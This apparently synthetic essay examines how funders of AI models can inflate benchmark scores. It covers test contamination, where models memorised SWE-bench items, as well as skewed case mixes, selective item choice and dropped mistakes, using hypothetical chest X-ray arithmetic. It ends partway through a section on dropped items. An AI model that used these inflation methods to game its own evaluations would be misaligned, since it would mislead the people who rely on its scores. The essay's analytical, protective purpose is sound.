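# Funders' influence on the test data of AI models, and how to guard against bias

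## Who pays for a model, who tests it, and where interests conflict

An AI model is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Often the same party pays to build a model and to test how well it works. That party may then influence both the examples the model learns from and the test questions used to show buyers, regulators or the public how good it is. A funder is any party that pays for a model, its test, or both. An evaluator is the person or organisation that builds or runs the test.

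A lot can depend on a model's test scores. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 publications on the weaknesses of AI tests, describes scores as central to the marketing of new AI tools. It cites an estimate that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to do well on a single test. Under the EU's AI Act, scores also help determine which general-purpose models count as a systemic risk.

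### Training data, test set, answer key and score

To build a model that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays, for example, a developer collects many X-rays with known diagnoses and adjusts the model's internal numbers step by step until its output mostly matches the diagnoses. Those X-rays are the training data. The developer uses a second, smaller collection to tune the settings that training doesn't change, and a third, the test set, to measure how well the finished model performs.

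Chalkidou, Shokraneh and colleagues (2022) say in *Recommendations for the development and use of imaging test sets* that test sets for health screening should be completely independent of the data used in development. Ideally, they should come from different hospitals, because patients at one hospital tend to resemble one another and scanners and working habits vary from place to place. The AI Act similarly defines testing data as data used for "an independent evaluation" that confirms a system's expected performance before it goes on the market (European Commission, *Article 3*). The term "validation data" causes confusion because in the AI Act it means the data used for tuning, while medical researchers often use "validation" for the final test.

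Each question or case in a test set is an item. The answer key holds the answers that count as correct, or the rules for grading them. X-rays don't come with a correct diagnosis, so the evaluator might rely on old radiology reports, a panel of experts, laboratory tests or what happened to the patient afterwards, and these can disagree. As Chalkidou and colleagues point out, a model that reads images better than the people behind the key will look worse than it is, because each of their mistakes that it avoids counts as an error.

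The score sums up how well the model's answers agree with the key, usually in one number. A benchmark is a test set with fixed scoring rules that people use to compare models. Any careful test also has a test specification, a written statement of what the test covers, in what proportions, and how the evaluator scores it.

### The X-ray example

Suppose that a company finances the pneumonia model, pays for its test as well, and hopes to sell the model to hospitals. The model is right on 95% of clear cases and on 70% of difficult ones, where an old scar or a blurred image makes the picture hard to read. Hospitals see equal numbers of each. Among 200 patients, then, the model gets 95 of the 100 clear cases right and 70 of the 100 difficult ones. That makes 165 out of 200:

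0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%

A model's true accuracy is the score it would get on a fair sample of its intended work. Inflation is the amount by which a reported score exceeds true accuracy, whatever the cause, intended or not. If a company's brochure gave 90% for a model with a true accuracy of 82.5%, the inflation would be 7.5 percentage points.

The figures are hypothetical and leave out chance. A real test of 200 X-rays could easily come out five points above or below 82.5% by luck alone. This is one reason Chalkidou and colleagues ask evaluators to report a confidence interval, a range that reflects this uncertainty.

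Plain accuracy is also a crude measure when a disease is rare. If one person in a thousand is ill, a model that calls everybody healthy is right 99.9% of the time but misses every ill person. Medical evaluators therefore report a model's accuracy separately for ill and healthy people. In the example, the 95% and the 70% each apply to both groups, so plain accuracy is adequate there.

### What happens to an item after training

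A test item measures ability only if the model has to work out the answer. Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. It may let the model answer from memory, in which case a correct answer doesn't show how the model would do on a new case.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents a case in detail. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems, each taken from a real bug in open-source software. The model gets the code and a description of the bug, and writes a fix. Hidden automated tests then check whether the fix works. The bugs and the original human fixes are public, and many developers train their models on the same repositories.

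To look for signs of memorization, OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns for each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or word-for-word details of the task for some tasks. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given little more than the task's ID.

Another task shows how this affects a score. The hidden checks required an option called "edit_only", which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. A programmer with only the description would probably have failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning included details about the option from the software's release notes.

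OpenAI compares the situation to students seeing an exam and its answers beforehand, and it has stopped reporting scores on this benchmark. The probing shows that models were exposed to the test material, but not how many points this added to their scores. That effect is hard to separate from the improvement in models' programming ability over the same period. OpenAI advised other developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later reported that pass rates on its public part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Much of that rise may be real progress, but the pass rates alone don't show how much.

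SWE-bench Verified leaked without anyone having to cheat, because its problems were public. A private test prevents that kind of leak, but its items can still leak through a funder who receives them because they paid for them.

### Four kinds of funder

Some developers pay for the tests that will rank their own models against their rivals'. OpenAI commissioned 300 advanced mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI for the FrontierMath benchmark. OpenAI owns these problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

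A client may order a model for its own use. The French developer Mistral AI sells a service called Forge, which organisations use to train models on their internal documents, code and records. Mistral AI's *Mistral Forge* lists ASML, Ericsson and the European Space Agency among the first partners. Clients can test a model against their own internal benchmarks before deploying it, so the same organisation may supply both the training data and the test. A client has less reason than a seller to want a flattering score, since it has to use the model, but the manager who argued for the purchase may still want one.

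Investors can fund evaluators as well as developers. LMArena runs a public ranking in which people compare answers from different models and vote for the better one. In January 2026, it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, in a round led by the venture firm Felicis and the University of California's investment arm (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In its announcement, LMArena cited rapid adoption by AI labs and revenue from an evaluation product launched the previous September. Its investors gain when it sells more evaluations, and its likely customers include labs whose models it ranks.

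Charities also pay for tests. The Gates Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Wellcome together announced $60 million for evaluations of AI health tools in low- and middle-income countries (Gates Foundation, *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI*, 2026). Only four of the 86 randomised trials of such tools worldwide between 2018 and 2023 took place in these countries.

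A charity can have a stake in a test's results even if it has no product to sell. Together with OpenAI, the Gates Foundation is putting $50 million, part of it as technology and technical help, into bringing AI to African health care. The two aim to reach 1,000 primary care clinics by 2028. Poor results for similar tools would be awkward for the foundation because it is helping to spread them.

One organisation can have several of these roles. ASML, a Dutch manufacturer of chip-making machines, is a client of Mistral AI and led one of its funding rounds.

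### Conflict of interest

Companies with something to sell have long paid for medical research, and the terms medicine uses to discuss conflicts of interest also work well for AI. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written by a committee of the US Institute of Medicine, defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. Primary interests are those the profession exists to serve, such as valid research and the welfare of patients. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends.

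The primary interest in testing an AI model is a score from which users can judge how the model will do in their own work. Sales, share prices and an evaluator's hope of the next contract are secondary interests. A conflict of interest exists when someone whose judgement others rely on stands to gain from one outcome.

According to the National Academies, a conflict of interest exists whether or not anyone gives way to it, so identifying one is a judgment about the situation and does not imply wrongdoing. If the X-ray company decides whether its evaluator gets more work next year, the evaluator has a conflict of interest even if every item in the test is fair. Most secondary interests are legitimate within limits. The committee focuses on money because it is easier to measure and regulate than ambition, not because it corrupts more. The committee also cites research suggesting that small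 gifts can sway decisions and that people may not notice the influence.

An evaluator might object that critics should judge the test and ignore the finances. The committee considered the same objection from doctors and researchers. It answered that outsiders can rarely establish motives, because professional work consists of many small decisions, most of which are defensible individually. Most people who depend on the results also can't check them, and those with the skill to do so may discover a problem only after the harm is done. This reasoning applies closely to AI tests. An evaluator who picks 200 X-rays makes 200 small choices, and hospital staff who read "90%" in a brochure see none of them. The objection is stronger where outsiders can repeat the test.

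Some evidence suggests that the risk is more than theoretical. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which outside evaluations often produced substantially lower scores than the models' developers had reported. Part of that gap may be innocent, because developers frequently word their instructions to the model in non-standard ways and probably know best how to get good work out of it. The gap is therefore consistent with both biased reporting and the developers' greater skill in using their models.

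### Seven powers over a test

Saying that a funder "influenced" a test is vague, because a test involves several separate decisions and a funder can control one without controlling the others. The table lists these decisions in roughly the order they come up.

| Power | What its holder controls | In the X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the purpose | The question that the test should answer | Whether the model can replace a radiologist or only sort the queue |
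| Setting the specification | What the test covers, in what proportions, and the scoring | Half clear cases and half difficult ones, or some other mix |
| Choosing the items | The particular cases that go in | Which 200 X-rays to take from a hospital's archive |
| Fixing the answer key | Which answers count as correct | Whether an expert panel or a laboratory test settles a doubtful shadow |
| Seeing the items | Access to the questions, the answers or both | Whether the company's engineers get copies of the images |
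| Running the test | The version of the model, its settings and the number of attempts | Whether the company or the evaluator operates the model |
| Deciding what to publish | Which results come out, when and in what form | Whether hospitals learn the score on difficult cases |

An evaluator can give a funder access to only some of a test's items. The shared part of the test consists of the items the funder has seen, and the held-out part consists of the items that the evaluator withholds, or whose answers it withholds.

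Real arrangements divide these powers very differently. The charity Open Philanthropy used its money mainly to set a purpose. It invited proposals for benchmarks of how close AI systems come to performing consequential real-world tasks. Through that call, it recommended a grant of $1.7 million to the Center for Open Science to develop a benchmark on scientific research.

In the health programme the Gates Foundation announced, the three charities chose the field and the regions. Two research organisations coordinate the review of applications and advise on study design. Local teams help lead the evaluations, and all findings are to be published open access. A company that trains a model through Forge and checks it against an internal benchmark can hold all seven powers, though it might mislead only its own staff and anyone who later relies on its claims.

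LMArena fits the table least well. Members of the public write the questions, and their votes replace an answer key, so investors don't need to be involved in either. But LMArena runs the ranking and decides what to publish.

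## Deciding what a funder may influence

A hospital that pays for a pneumonia model has good reason to influence what the model learns from. Suppose it supplies several thousand X-rays of scarred lungs, and training on them raises the model's accuracy on difficult cases from 70% to 80%. True accuracy then rises from 82.5% to 87.5%:

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 80% = 87.5%

Unlike influence over training data, influence over test data changes what people believe a model can do without changing what it can do. Suppose a hospital influences a model's training data, and five more patients in every hundred get a correct reading as a result. If the hospital had instead persuaded the evaluator to drop some of the hardest X-rays from the test, the score might have risen just as much without helping a single patient.

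A funder's influence over training data needs much less justification than its influence over test data. A funder can still do damage, for instance by insisting on cheap training examples that leave out some groups of patients. But that damage lowers the model's real ability, and a good test from another source should show it.

### When one party shapes both

That protection weakens when the same party also supplies the test. Suppose the X-ray company takes all its images, for training and for testing, from clinics with modern fixed scanners. At the hospital that buys the model, a fifth of X-rays come from portable bedside machines. The model has never met such images and gets only 60% of them right. The test still gives 82.5%, but true accuracy at this hospital is lower:

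0.8 × 82.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 78%

The inflation is 4.5 points, although nobody cheated and no item leaked. An outside evaluator might also have overlooked portable machines, but only by making the same mistake independently.

Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, simulated a subtler version of the problem, in which two companies each sell training data to developers and also rank the developers' models. OpenAI's GPT-4o stood in for one company's staff, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the other's. Each answered the same 10,000 instructions, and Bansal and Maini trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. Both copies then answered 805 new queries, and GPT-4o and Claude separately judged which copy's answers were better.

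The copy trained on Claude's answers won 49% of the comparisons when GPT-4o was the judge and 61% when Claude was. On the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, the copy nearly tied under GPT-4o and led by 81 points under Claude. Neither company had shared any test items, and the two judges ranked almost equally on a public leaderboard at the time.

A difference of 12 points over about 800 comparisons is too large to be due to chance. However, the experiment had no neutral judge, so we can't tell how far either verdict was from a fair one. Human staff may also have weaker preferences for their own style than language models do. Scale AI actually has this double role. It sells training data and runs a private leaderboard, SEAL, which ranks models from customers such as OpenAI. Bansal and Maini saw no sign of the effect in SEAL's rankings.

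### The argument for excluding funders

The argument for keeping funders away from tests has three premises: the funder gains from a high score, a funder who controls the test can raise the score without improving the model, and readers can't correct for this. If all three are true, readers can't tell whether a high score reflects the model's ability or the funder's influence.

A company that sells a model gains from a high test score. It is less clear that a client who has to live with the model does, and on some tests a funder may prefer a low score. For example, a developer whose model is tested for its ability to help build weapons would usually prefer a low score, since a high one may bring restrictions. Decisions about a funder's influence should therefore depend on whether the funder gains from one particular result, whether high or low.

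How much a funder can raise a score depends on what it controls. A funder who sets the purpose can pick an easy question, such as whether the model can sort the queue of X-rays, but readers can see which question it picked. Choosing easy items, writing a generous answer key or training on items seen in advance can all raise a score without readers knowing. Researchers have studied funders' influence longest in drug trials, where company sponsorship is associated with more favourable results.

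Whether readers can correct a score depends on what the evaluator publishes. Suppose the brochure gives the model's accuracy on clear and difficult X-rays separately, as 95% and 70%. A hospital where 60% of cases are difficult can then work out its own figure:

0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%

If a hospital has separate scores for each type of case, it can weight them to match its own mix of cases, and the funder's choice of mix then doesn't matter. But reweighting can't correct for leaked test items or a lenient answer key, because these inflate the separate scores themselves.

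Knowing who paid for a test does little to help readers correct its scores. If half of all funder-controlled scores are accurate and the other half are ten points too high, a reader who subtracts five points from every score will be wrong by five points every time. This also hurts honest funders, whose accurate scores are marked down.

The argument therefore applies most strongly to sellers and to the kinds of influence they can exert without others noticing. It is a much weaker reason to stop a hospital from saying what it wants to know.

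### What funders know and pay for

An evaluator with no stake in the result may also know little about how people will use the model. Governments' AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, met a version of this problem in a joint exercise in 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which brought regional risks into the test. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the scoring used their tools. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues can't show that the division of work caused these failures, but the people best placed to notice them had the least control over the scoring.

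A client that pays for a test can have the same kind of knowledge. A hospital knows how many of its X-rays come from portable machines, which mistakes are dangerous and which ones a doctor would catch anyway. If the evaluator ignores this knowledge to stay independent, the test may be unbiased but measure performance on work that nobody does.

Developers have another kind of knowledge. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at Oxford, point out in their memo *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that private companies have much of the data and expertise needed to build tests. Some methods also require repeated access to a particular model, because evaluators have to learn by trial and error how to bring out its abilities. An outsider who does this badly will underrate the model, and underrating a dangerous ability could be worse than inflating a score used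 for sales.

Thurnherr and colleagues note that AI companies stand to gain most from advanced models, so arguably they should pay most of the cost of testing them. Excluding every funder with a stake could leave a small evaluator with no test at all. But Thurnherr and colleagues also warn that outside evaluators who depend on AI companies for further work may produce favourable assessments to keep their customers.

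Most of this supports letting funders share what they know while leaving the choices to the evaluator. The hospital can tell the evaluator what mix of cases it sees and hand over 5,000 old X-rays, from which the evaluator draws 200 at random. The developer can write down the settings that suit its model, and the evaluator can decide whether to use them.

Money is harder to separate from control, because a funder can stop paying. Adan and colleagues studied this in 12 African evaluation projects. They distinguished authority over a test's design from authority over the computing power, data, funding and model access it depends on. Projects that African teams designed but ran on outsiders' resources were at most partly independent. Only two projects were highly independent, and in both the team also controlled the resources. One of these, by the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI, was funded by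 a charitable grant.

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the result follows partly from their definitions, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Their treatment of funding is still useful. They count a grant as under the evaluator's control if the funder can't withdraw it at will during the project, but free computing credits from an AI provider as only partly so. A funder with no formal power over a test can still influence it if the evaluator depends on the funder's goodwill for the next month's computing.

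The US military makes the tested party pay for testing without giving it control. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, the budget for a weapon system also pays for its operational tests, which check whether the weapon works in realistic conditions. But for major programmes, testing can't start until the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the plan and its planned funding in writing, so a programme can't underfund its own test unnoticed.

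### A high score or an accurate one

Whether a funder wants a high score or an accurate one depends largely on who pays for the model's mistakes. Suppose a company sells a hospital a model to read its 10,000 chest X-rays a year. The model saves the hospital $300,000 in staff time, but the licence costs $60,000 and each wrong reading costs $200. At the 90% accuracy claimed in the company's brochure, the model would make 1,000 wrong readings and the hospital would gain $40,000 that year. At its true accuracy of 82.5%, it makes 1,750 and the hospital loses $110,000. The company collects its $60,000 as long as the hospital believes the brochure.

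If the hospital had paid for the test, it would have wanted the lower figure, which would have saved it $110,000. A contract can also give the company a financial reason to avoid an inflated score, for example by requiring it to refund the fee and cover the losses whenever accuracy in use falls below 88%.

#### Defence research and NIST

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a funder that wanted accurate scores, did much to shape modern AI benchmarks. It was one of the main funders of early AI research. In interviews for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), a study of language research, researchers who remember that period described "patient money" that came without required results. People judged a system by whether its demonstration impressed them.

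In the late 1980s, DARPA adopted what is now called the Common Task Framework. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how researchers worked on concrete problems with public training data, then had their systems tested on unseen data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency with no system of its own to sell, ran many of the speech tests. DARPA was deciding which methods to fund next, and an inflated score would have led it to waste money on a weak system. It therefore had a strong reason to withhold the test data from the researchers it funded.

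Researchers also benefited. According to *More than Marketing?* (2024), a study of how practitioners use benchmarks, DARPA's efficient speech-to-text evaluation let researchers measure progress often and improve their systems step by step. Previously, they had to wait for infrequent evaluations.

DARPA's influence had a drawback, though. One researcher interviewed for *To Build Our Future* remembered the agency funding "crazy" ideas that might lead to a breakthrough. The same researcher said that under Anthony Tether, who became director in 2001, the demand every year was "show me the metrics." This is one person's recollection, and others may see the change differently. But it shows how a funder can keep a test unbiased and still narrow a field to whatever the test measures.

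NIST tests commercial sellers' face recognition software in a similar way. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, describes the arrangement. Any company may submit an algorithm. NIST runs all of them on the same images in the same environment, and often keeps the images secret even after the test. It then publishes detailed reports on rankings, errors and differences between demographic groups. NIST doesn't earn more if a particular company wins, and government agencies that rely on the results scrutinise its methods.

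#### The Netflix Prize

A private company can have the same interest in accuracy. In 2006, Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings at least 10% more accurately than its own system. It released about 100 million ratings by 480,000 customers and held back roughly three million others for testing. Netflix showed contestants their scores on half of these but used the other half to decide the prize.

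Netflix paid for the Netflix Prize, owned the data, wrote the rules and held the answer key. But inflating a team's improvement to the 10% needed to win would have cost Netflix $1 million for progress that didn't exist. If anything, it had a reason to want results just below 10%, because it would then keep the money. The fixed formula for measuring error left Netflix little room to lower the scores.

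A team with statisticians from AT&T Labs won the contest in 2009 by blending hundreds of models. Netflix never used the full winning system. FlowingData's *Why 1m Netflix algorithm never went to production* (2012) quotes the company's explanation that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". By then Netflix was also moving from posting DVDs to streaming. Star ratings had been its main evidence of whether customers liked a film, but with streaming it could see directly what they watched. Netflix did use some methods from the contest, and the scores were accurate throughout, but they measured something that came to matter less to the company.

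#### Buyers who want a pass

Buyers do not always want the truth about what they are buying, as US weapons testing shows. The armed services have to fight with the weapons they order, so they should want realistic tests more than anyone. But Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019) quotes Senator William Roth, who told a 1983 hearing that contractors wanted to reach production quickly, and so did officers and civilians inside the Pentagon, "because their names, their reputations are at stake".

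The Heritage Foundation's *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons* quotes a senior congressional staffer who compared the Defense Department to students who write and grade their own exams. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, later reported that conflicts of interest among the officials buying weapons had led to inadequate tests, and that the armed forces had received new systems that performed poorly.

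After a 1971 law required reports on operational tests, the Pentagon told each service to assign the testing to field commands that were independent of the developers and, according to the National Academies, also of the eventual users. In 1983 Congress added an independent director, who now approves test plans. According to later GAO testimony, these reforms arose from a fear in Congress that the services were not testing weapons thoroughly or realistically.

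So we need to ask what the people who influence a test stand to lose, as well as what their organisation does. The officials who had a say in the weapon's test had staked their careers on it, while the soldiers who would have to use a bad weapon had no say. A hospital has a similar split between the manager who championed a model and the doctors who will work with it. A buyer's interests can also change, because someone who wanted to know which model was best before choosing may prefer not to find out after signing and announcing the contract.

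Even a buyer who wants accuracy may not want to pay for rigorous testing. *More than Marketing?* cites an older distinction from computer hardware testing between public buyers, who must compare suppliers fairly and thoroughly, and private buyers, who may settle for cheaper and less rigorous tests.

### Three positions

#### Full separation

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes running AI tests like supervised exams, so that their fairness comes from how they are built and doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill. Questions would stay secret until a model is tested, every model would run in the same sealed environment, and a network of outside reviewers would set the rules and check the questions. Developers would pay only for the computing their models use. One danger the paper names is collusion, in which benchmark makers tailor a test to suit a particular developer.

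Bansal and Maini also call for separating the organisations that train models from those that evaluate them. US law already requires weapons testing to be separate from the seller. Under *Title 10*, a contractor's employees may not take part in operational tests of its own system, and a contractor that helped develop the system may not help set the criteria for judging it.

The law makes a sensible exception for contractor staff, who may take part to the extent that the Pentagon plans for them to operate or maintain the weapon in combat, since a test without them would be less realistic. The director may also hire advisers who worked on the system if there are enough safeguards, and the Inspector General reviews each such decision. Even a strict separation therefore needs some way to use scarce knowledge held by the people it excludes.

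Keeping a test separate from its funder is difficult. Wohnig and colleagues admit that secret questions and supervised runs take more effort at the start, and their reviewers need both expertise and independence. In a small field, experts often lack independence because many of them work for the companies that develop the models.

#### Input into the specification only

A middle course is to let the funder help decide what the test should measure but keep it away from the test items. The clearest basis for this is a proposal by Truong and colleagues to make a benchmark's design public and keep its content private. The design covers what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so, while the content covers the questions, answer key and scoring rules.

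They model their approach on the SAT, the American college admission test. The College Board publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades, but keeps current questions secret. Critics can therefore dispute what the test measures without anyone learning the answers in advance. They argue that an AI test needs even tighter security because the evaluator often has to send every question to the developer's servers, which may record it.

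The proposal mainly covers who may see what, and leaves open who should write the design. A public specification can still favour the party that wrote it, but readers can spot that bias much more easily than a bias in the choice of 200 secret X-rays. A funder's input is therefore easiest to defend when it goes into a published specification.

It is also somewhat unclear whether scoring should be private or public. Truong and colleagues include the rules for adding up results in the private content, but elsewhere they list scoring methods among the things to publish. Both choices have drawbacks. For example, if the rules are public, a developer who sees that difficult X-rays count for only a tenth of the score can neglect them.

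In one economic model, the evaluator can compromise by publishing two possible sets of weights and saying that it will choose between them at random, so that the developer has to work on everything. In the model, this can beat any fully open scheme if the developer dislikes risk and knows better than the evaluator which skills come easily to it. The advantage depends on the developer being one that would otherwise game the test. Openness works as intended when, for example, a hospital says that difficult cases matter most and the developer responds by getting better at them.

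Truong and colleagues also describe two opposing views. Some people want everything public, because secrecy favours those with privileged access, and would deal with contamination by continually adding new questions. Others think models memorise so much that secrecy must take priority over openness.

#### Full input with disclosure

Thurnherr and colleagues come closest to accepting tests that an AI company builds for its own models, but only under certain conditions. They compare four arrangements: a government institute builds the test alone, it builds the test with hired experts, outside organisations build it with grants, or the AI company builds it. They would first ask who is able to build a given test, and then who among those is suitable. If a capable party's interests differ from the public's, its suitability depends on whether a public body could detect a test that doesn't work,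 and how soon.

For example, they would leave it to government institutes to test whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because that test may need classified information and deep access to the model. To test whether a model helps people misuse unclassified information, they would fund several outside groups and possibly also require companies to build tests that others can verify. They suggest that companies publish reports on their tests and give regulators fuller versions.

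This is a good answer to the shortage of expertise, but verification takes expertise too, and a regulator that can't build a test may struggle to see what is wrong with one. Disclosure without verification leaves the reader in the same position as the buyer of the X-ray model, who knew that the seller had paid but couldn't tell how much difference it made. Bansal and Maini propose that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" in addition to separation, not in place of it.

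When outsiders will rely on a test's score, the best starting point is to let funders contribute to a public specification. This draws on most of what funders know without giving them powers they could use in secret. Full separation is worth its drawbacks when the funder sells the model and a wrong score could do serious harm. Full input is reasonable when the funder itself bears the loss from a wrong score, as Netflix did, or when others can repeat the test.

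### Which powers for which funder

The purpose of a test is the safest thing to let a funder influence, because anyone can read the purpose next to the score. A client or charity can reasonably decide what it wants to find out. A seller can propose a question, provided that it doesn't use a narrow result to make a broad claim in its advertising.

A client should also have a strong influence on the specification, since it knows its own mix of cases. It should commit to that mix in writing before any model is tested, while it has no favourite. A seller's engineers may know of weaknesses that the evaluator hasn't thought of, so their written comments are worth having.

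A funder can usefully contribute test items by supplying a large pool from which the evaluator draws. A client's doctors can join the expert panel that sets the answer key, as long as they don't know what the model answered. A seller needs to see a few examples to understand the format, and these form the shared part of the test. A client can see more, but only if it did not help train the model and passes nothing on to those who did.

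Developers often get better results from their own models than outsiders do, so they should supply instructions for running the test, which the evaluator should follow and publish. No funder needs a veto over the results of a test that others will rely on. Investors have the weakest case for influencing the test, because they rarely know anything about the model's use that the evaluator couldn't learn from a client.

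The table applies when other people will rely on the score. A client that trains and tests a model only for its own use can hold every power in the table, but if it later quotes the score to outsiders, the seller's column applies to it.

| Power | Developer that sells the model | Client that will use the model | Investor | Charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the purpose | May propose | Yes | No | Yes |
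| Setting the specification | Written, public comments | Yes, before any model takes the test | No | Written, public comments |
| Choosing the items | No | May supply a pool for the evaluator to draw from | No | No |
| Fixing the answer key | No | May supply experts who don't see the model's answers | No | No |
| Seeing the items | Shared part only | Yes, if it keeps them from the developer | No | Shared part only |
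| Running the test | Supplies the model and instructions | May repeat the test on its own cases | No | No |
| Deciding what to publish | No | No veto | No | No veto |

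## How the choice of questions and answers changes a score

A funder can raise a model's score by influencing which cases go into the test, which are dropped, or which answers count as correct. It can do this without seeing the finished test or lying to anyone. People who do this often believe, sometimes correctly, that they are improving the test.

### The mix of cases

The score on a test with several kinds of item is a weighted average. Each kind contributes the model's accuracy on it, multiplied by its share of the test:

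score = share₁ × accuracy₁ + share₂ × accuracy₂ + …

The accuracies depend on the model, but the shares depend on whoever writes the test specification. The pneumonia model is right on 95% of clear X-rays and 70% of difficult ones, and hospitals see equal numbers of each, so its true accuracy is 82.5%. Now let the company that sells it persuade the evaluator to make 80% of the test clear cases:

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

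Every X-ray in this test is genuine, every diagnosis in the answer key is correct, and the model has met none of the images before. The company may even have a respectable argument for the mix, for example that most chest X-rays nationwide come from routine check-ups. The inflation is still 7.5 points. With two kinds of item, it equals the excess share of easy cases times the gap in accuracy between easy and difficult ones:

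(0.8 − 0.5) × 25 points = 7.5 points

The mix therefore matters little for a model that does about equally well on everything, and a lot for an uneven one.

The mix of clear and difficult cases can also change which model comes first. A rival that gets 90% of clear cases and 80% of difficult ones right has a true accuracy of 85%, so hospitals should prefer it to the company's model. On the company's test, the rival scores 88%, which is lower than the company's model. The two models tie when two thirds of the cases are clear, and the company's model scores higher when the share is larger.

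Something similar may be happening with software that turns scanned documents into text. In *The Benchmark Creator Is Almost Always on the Podium*, Omer (2026) looked at ten public benchmarks that included a product from the benchmark's own creator or sponsor. That product finished in the top three on all ten and came first on seven. HunyuanOCR, whose development Tencent leads, came first on a benchmark by Tencent researchers and 18th on another organisation's. Omer thinks one cause is that teams build a benchmark around failures that existing tests overlook, and have usually built their product to avoid the same failures.

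The count isn't enough to separate this from other causes, such as better settings for the benchmark creator's own product or repeated testing against the benchmark. Teams that understand a problem well enough to write a test for it may also make better products. Omer writes for Artifex, which has its own document engine, but the article's advice to ignore the creator's own row in the ranking and use the rest is still sensible.

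If an evaluator publishes the test specification before the developer trains the model, nobody can choose the proportions of cases to suit the model, because nobody yet knows which cases it will handle well. This is less effective for the second version of a product, because the developer already knows which cases the first version handled well. The proportions should therefore come from a source that the funder doesn't control, such as a hospital's records for the previous year.

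### Which items represent each kind

Fixed proportions still leave a choice within each kind. Say that half of the difficult X-rays show old scars and half are blurred, and that the model gets 80% of the scarred lungs right but only 60% of the blurred images. Someone who fills the difficult half of the test with scarred lungs alone has followed the specification to the letter, and the score rises to 87.5%:

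0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 80% = 87.5%

The evaluator could set separate quotas for scars and blurs, but quotas will always miss some finer differences. A random draw addresses all of these differences at once. The evaluator collects a pool much larger than the test, and a computer picks items from it at random.

A funder may add to the pool, since it often has rare cases that nobody else can supply. But a large contribution can shift the pool's mix. If the evaluator has 4,000 X-rays, half of them clear, and the company adds 1,000 clear ones, 60% of the pool is clear, and a simple random draw would give an expected score of 85%. The evaluator can avoid this by drawing a fixed number of X-rays of each kind.

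The remaining danger is that the funder's items are easier than other people's, among both the clear cases and the difficult ones. This raises the score by the funder's share of the test times the difference in the model's accuracy between the funder's items and the rest. If a quarter of the items come from the funder, and the model does eight points better on them than on the rest, the score rises by two points. A cap on the funder's share therefore also limits the inflation.

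#### Selecting for quality

Selecting questions can make a score more accurate. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of 500 programming problems described earlier, because it suspected that the original SWE-bench was underrating models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, with three reviewers for each, looking for vague problem descriptions and hidden checks that would reject a valid fix. OpenAI removed a task if even one reviewer had a serious objection, which eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. From the remainder, it kept as many long tasks as possible and drew the others at random. OpenAI's own model, GPT-4o, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one.

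OpenAI had chosen the items for a test of its own model, and the model's score had doubled. The score could have risen because the review removed broken tasks, as OpenAI intended, or because it removed difficult ones. OpenAI acknowledged that the new set had a larger share of quick tasks, and compared scores within each level of difficulty to check how much this mattered. If only the mix of difficulty had changed, these scores would have stayed the same. They rose, most clearly in the two easiest levels, which had the most tasks.

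This is good evidence that many of the removed tasks were broken, but some may only have been difficult. One reviewer may find a description too vague when another finds it merely demanding, and the strict rule removed both kinds of task. OpenAI published the reviewers' ratings for every task, so a sceptic can apply a milder rule and see what happens to the scores.

### Dropped items

Evaluators sometimes drop items after building a test, usually because the items seem flawed. This is harmless if the reason has nothing to do with the model's answers. The pneumonia model reads 165 of 200 X-rays correctly, a score of 82.5%. If the evaluator drops ten X-rays at random, the expected score stays the same. But if the evaluator looks through the model's mistakes and drops ten images as too blurred to be fair, the score rises to 165 out of 190, or 86.8%. Some of the images the model read correctly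 may be just as blurred, but the evaluator checked only the mistakes.

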